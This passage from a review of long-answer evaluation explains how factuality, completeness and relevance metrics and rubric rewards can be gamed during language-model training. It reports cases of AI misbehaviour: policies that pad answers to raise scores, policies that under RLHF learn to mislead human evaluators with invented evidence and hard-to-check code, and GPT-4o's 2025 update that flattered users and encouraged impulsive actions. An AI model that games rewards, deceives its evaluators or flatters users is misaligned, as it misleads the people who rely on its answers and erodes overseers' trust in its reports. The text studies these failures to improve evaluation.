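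Updating a rubric can fix its omissions if a person or model finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for them before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as France's capital but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The cycle runs up to seven times.

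Pairwise accuracy was 77.1% with the revised rubrics, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly and 74.0% for the best existing method. More importantly, training with the revised rubrics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%, while training with directly written ones raised it to 30.2%. These tests measure general helpfulness, so they don't show whether long answers became more factual. A policy may also find defects in the rubrics during training that the attacking model missed. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training for this reason, but they haven't tested it.

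Negative criteria work best against faults that a developer can describe in advance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one such criterion, which requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without lowering coverage. These are large gains for a one-sentence criterion, but it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check.

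A ban on false statements is harder to enforce, because the judge must know which statements are false. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, the share of correctness criteria met rose only from 36.2% to 39.1%. The training judge also caught padding more often than omissions when it applied the appropriateness criterion. It marked that criterion as failed for 54% of the untrained policy's answers, 82% after the researchers added terms from the rubric, and only 57% after they deleted the answer's key sentence.

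## Measuring the three qualities in the trained policy's answers

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubrics and the untrained policy when they didn't, so whether training appears to have worked can depend on the test. Final tests are also proxies. They count the claims a web search supports, the listed points an answer covers, or the people who approve of it, and all these numbers can rise while the answers get worse.

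### Splitting an answer into claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial models for biographies of 183 people. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so the team scored smaller units. Annotators split each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked whether Wikipedia supported them. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported atomic facts in its biographies. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Facts near the end of a biography were supported less often than those near the start.

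The score leaves out refusals. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If a refusal counts as zero, ChatGPT scores 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, so ChatGPT's lead shrinks from 15.8 points to 7.7. Neither treatment is clearly right, because a refusal contains no false statements but also no information.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, and later methods automate it. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) has a language model extract the facts, rewrite vague ones, discard irrelevant ones and search Google for evidence on the rest. *ElementCheck* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE also extracts statements not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and splits some sentences into overlapping claims, so one fact can count several times. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that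 evidence could confirm or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. Annotators compared the two methods' lists of claims 360 times and preferred SAFE's only 26 times. However, to save time and money, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims.

Trivial claims are an easy way to raise the score. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score for factual precision. It therefore counts only claims that are informative and different from each other.

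A claim that VeriScore counts as "unsupported" may still be true, because the label covers both claims that the search results contradict and claims for which they are inconclusive. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with the top search results for each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for the other 135, so about 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample were inconclusive. A policy can therefore raise its score by replacing obscure facts with well-documented ones, even if the obscure facts were true.

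The choice of evidence can greatly change the score. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, also tested biographies of 183 people from the FActScore benchmark, using an automated check against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini had a factual precision of 13.3%, compared with 58.3% for the much older ChatGPT in the original study. The newer model is unlikely to have been so much worse. The retrieved passages probably covered less than the full articles that human annotators could read, since most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted.

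Errors can also arise when a model splits an answer into separate claims. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 facts that SAFE's method had extracted from answers to real users' questions, and found that about 12.7% lacked necessary context. One answer explained that gold could lose 20–50% of its price if demand for jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact left out the condition, so a checker would assess a prediction that the answer never made. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), by contrast, two of the researchers checked 410 claims from another extraction method and found one misstatement and 13 claims (3.2%) that lacked context. Their texts were mostly factual descriptions, so extraction is probably reliable for lists of facts and less so for arguments with conditions.

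### Combining precision and recall

A policy can get perfect factual precision by stating one safe fact. To prevent this, SAFE's developers introduced F1@K, which also gives credit for the number of supported claims. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $S$ of them have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\Big(1,\frac{S}{K}\Big), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why researchers use a fixed number: for open-ended questions, they consider it infeasible to list every fact that an answer should contain.

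Here are two answers scored with $K = 10$:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Long | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The long answer scores higher, although it has five unsupported claims and the short one has none. For answers with up to $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. An extra claim then raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer this threshold is 37.5%, so adding a claim that is probably unsupported can still raise its expected score.

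This kind of recall measures how many claims an answer makes, whether or not they include the ones the reader needs. For example, ten true statements about Arthur Meighen's childhood would get full recall for the question "Who was Canada's prime minister in 1920?"

The choice of $K$ can also determine which answer scores higher. With $K = 5$, the short answer would score 1 and beat the long one. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, so adding wordier models to the comparison lowers the scores of brief answers. *FactAlign* (2024) sets $K$ to 100 and adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. With $K = 100$, an answer with six supported claims and no errors would score 0.11.

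Amatya and colleagues set $K$ to 20 and 19 on their two tests of long answers. They found that the choice of $K$, the source of evidence and the judge each changed the results more than any of the five training methods did. Small gains in F1@K are therefore hard to compare across papers.

### Listing what a complete answer needs

To measure completeness directly, researchers need a list of required points. Liu and colleagues built such lists for 1,096 questions in a benchmark called FactRBench. For some questions they took facts from highly rated Reddit answers. For others they collected facts from four language models' answers and kept those that a web search supported, so a fact that all four models left out can't count as missing. Because the lists often contain dozens of facts, a concise answer can look incomplete even if it contains everything the reader wanted.

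Jafari and colleagues address this by weighting the facts. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into a weight. Recall is then the weighted share of facts that the answer covers, calculated the same way as a rubric reward.

Suppose the list for the Canadian question contains Borden's term, Meighen's term and Meighen's return as party leader in 1941. The first two get top ratings, the third gets 1 for relevance and 3 for importance, and relevance and importance count equally. The weights are then 1, 1 and 0.25. An answer that gives only the two terms has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 89%.

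Some questions have no fixed set of required facts. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is necessary. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses checks such as "mention at least 2 of the following" for such questions. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, with about 15 checks per question.

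Unlike the simple yes-or-no verdicts of most rubrics, GAMUT's verdicts distinguish an omission from an error. If an answer meets $M$ checks, partly meets $Q$, misses $S$ and contradicts $C$, its score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5\,Q - 2\,C}{M + Q + S + 2\,C}$$

An answer that meets three of four checks and says nothing about the fourth scores 0.75. If it contradicts the fourth, it scores 0.20. The benchmark computes this separately for critical, valuable and background points, then combines the three scores with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are some of the results for 14 models:

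| Model | GAMUT score | Points missing | Points contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

The last two columns show differences that are not visible in the overall score. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest points but missed more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-VL missed slightly fewer points than GPT-5.4 but contradicted nearly twice as many. Some omissions come from misreading the picture, since Gemini's score rose to 73.7% when the question named the subject.

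GAMUT measures completeness much better than a count of claims does, but it doesn't replace a test of factuality or relevance. An answer isn't penalised for digressions or for false statements about things outside the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the lists, and two Gemini models ranked highest. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking when it graded the answers, so biased grading is an unlikely explanation. But both judges used the same lists, so changing the judge wouldn't show whether the lists favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention. Human annotators revised every list, which should reduce any such bias.

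### Finding what doesn't belong

Measuring relevance requires someone to mark material that the question didn't call for. FActScore's annotators could label a fact "irrelevant", and they gave 14.8% of PerplexityAI's facts that label, often because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about. The published percentages show that these facts stayed in the total and lowered the score, just as unsupported facts did.

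Automated methods are usually more lenient. Song and colleagues left a relevance check out of VeriScore because SAFE's check was slow and removed claims worth verifying. As a result, VeriScore gives credit for true statements that don't answer the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, factual precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

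The way a metric treats irrelevant claims can change which answer scores higher. Suppose five of the 15 supported claims in the long answer above are digressions. If the metric excludes them entirely, the long answer has ten supported claims out of 15 and still scores higher, with an F1@10 of 0.80 against the short answer's 0.75. If the metric counts them in the total but gives no credit for them, the long answer has ten out of 20 and scores lower, at 0.67. The second method better reflects the reader's effort, because the reader has to read the digressions.

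Counting claims also misses padding that makes no claim, such as a paragraph that announces what the next one will cover. Marking passages, as Wu and colleagues' annotators did, can catch this padding, but those annotators agreed least about relevance.

### How far judges and people agree

Agreement is high when the question is narrow and the evidence is at hand, and lower when it takes more interpretation.

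| Question | Who answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does Wikipedia support this fact? | Two annotators | 88–96% |
| Do the search results support this claim? | Three annotators | All three agreed on 82% |
| Does this extracted fact lack context? | One language model and people | Cohen's kappa of 0.33 |
| Does this answer meet the criterion? | Strong judges and experts | Macro-F1 of 79–81 |

The last row comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who note that the figures are within the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks. A strong judge may therefore be about as reliable as a second expert at applying a given criterion. The evidence on completeness is weaker. On GAMUT, the scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave each model were within 1.8 points of each other, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Qwen3-VL 235B ranked the models almost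 identically but scored most of them 4 to 11 points higher.

Overall agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Compared with the majority of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%. A smaller Qwen judge wrongly gave credit on 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly withheld it on 1.0%. These errors don't average out over a large test set, because most favour the answer.

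### Higher approval without better answers

People judge answers much less reliably when they don't have time to check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies and then paid people to judge whether the answers were right. One task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. In the other task, the policy wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

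For the reading task, the team tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests of their own. The final evaluation covered 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
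|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column compares answers from before and after training, but only for questions that the policy got wrong both times. In the first setting, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

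The evaluators tried just as hard on the trained policy's answers. They used the full three minutes for both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the answers were correct more often, and the evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less.

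Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to identify correct answers, so persuasive writing was the main way to earn reward. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

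Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had the policy reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the passage for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

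Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many companies also have to shorten long texts, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model hurried raters, but a careful developer would try to avoid both conditions.

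The critique makes it doubtful that standard training usually has this effect, but it weakens the finding about human evaluation less. Whatever caused the policy to change, evaluators with access to the passage approved more wrong answers after training, so a developer who relied on their approval would have seen an improvement when there was almost none.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing.

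OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline tests, which covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. A/B test results suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive test results, and it relied on the test results.

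The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked an answer when they read it. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters and agrees with them, and also prefer the model that wrote it. OpenAI published no scores from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or how much of it came from the thumbs-up ratings.

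The company also said it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early and give feedback.

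### Designing the final test

The final grader should not be used in training, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel was not, and should preferably have different weaknesses from the training grader. Amatya and colleagues scored every method with VeriScore, which also supplies the reward in Chen and colleagues' method, so any fault in VeriScore that this training exploits would also raise the final score. For factuality, a grader that looks up evidence is more independent than another judge that relies on memory.

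Reporting each quality separately lets readers apply their own priorities. For factuality, a developer can publish the numbers of supported, contradicted and unresolved claims, which also let anyone recompute F1@K for each answer with a different $K$. For completeness, the developer can report the shares of required points that the answers cover, omit and contradict. For relevance, it can report the share of claims that don't address the question and the amount of repetition. It should also report average length, because an answer three times as long will usually cover more points and contain more errors, even if the policy has learned nothing about the subject.

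Experts should check a sample of the trained policy's answers. Training can change a judge's error rate, as it did for the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, so measuring that rate on the starting policy isn't enough. The experts need sources and enough time to use them, and they shouldn't know which policy wrote which answer.

Such checks can be fairly cheap. If about 80% of claims have support, detecting a difference of five percentage points between two policies with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes roughly 1,000 claims from each. FActScore's biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts and cost $4 each to check, so checking 1,000 facts would have cost between $100 and $160. A real test would need more claims, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, and doctors charge more than the freelancers who checked the biographies. Even at ten times the price, the check would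 cost less than a human study of Frick and colleagues' nine policies with experts in place of volunteers, where 12,190 votes at $4 each would cost about $49,000.
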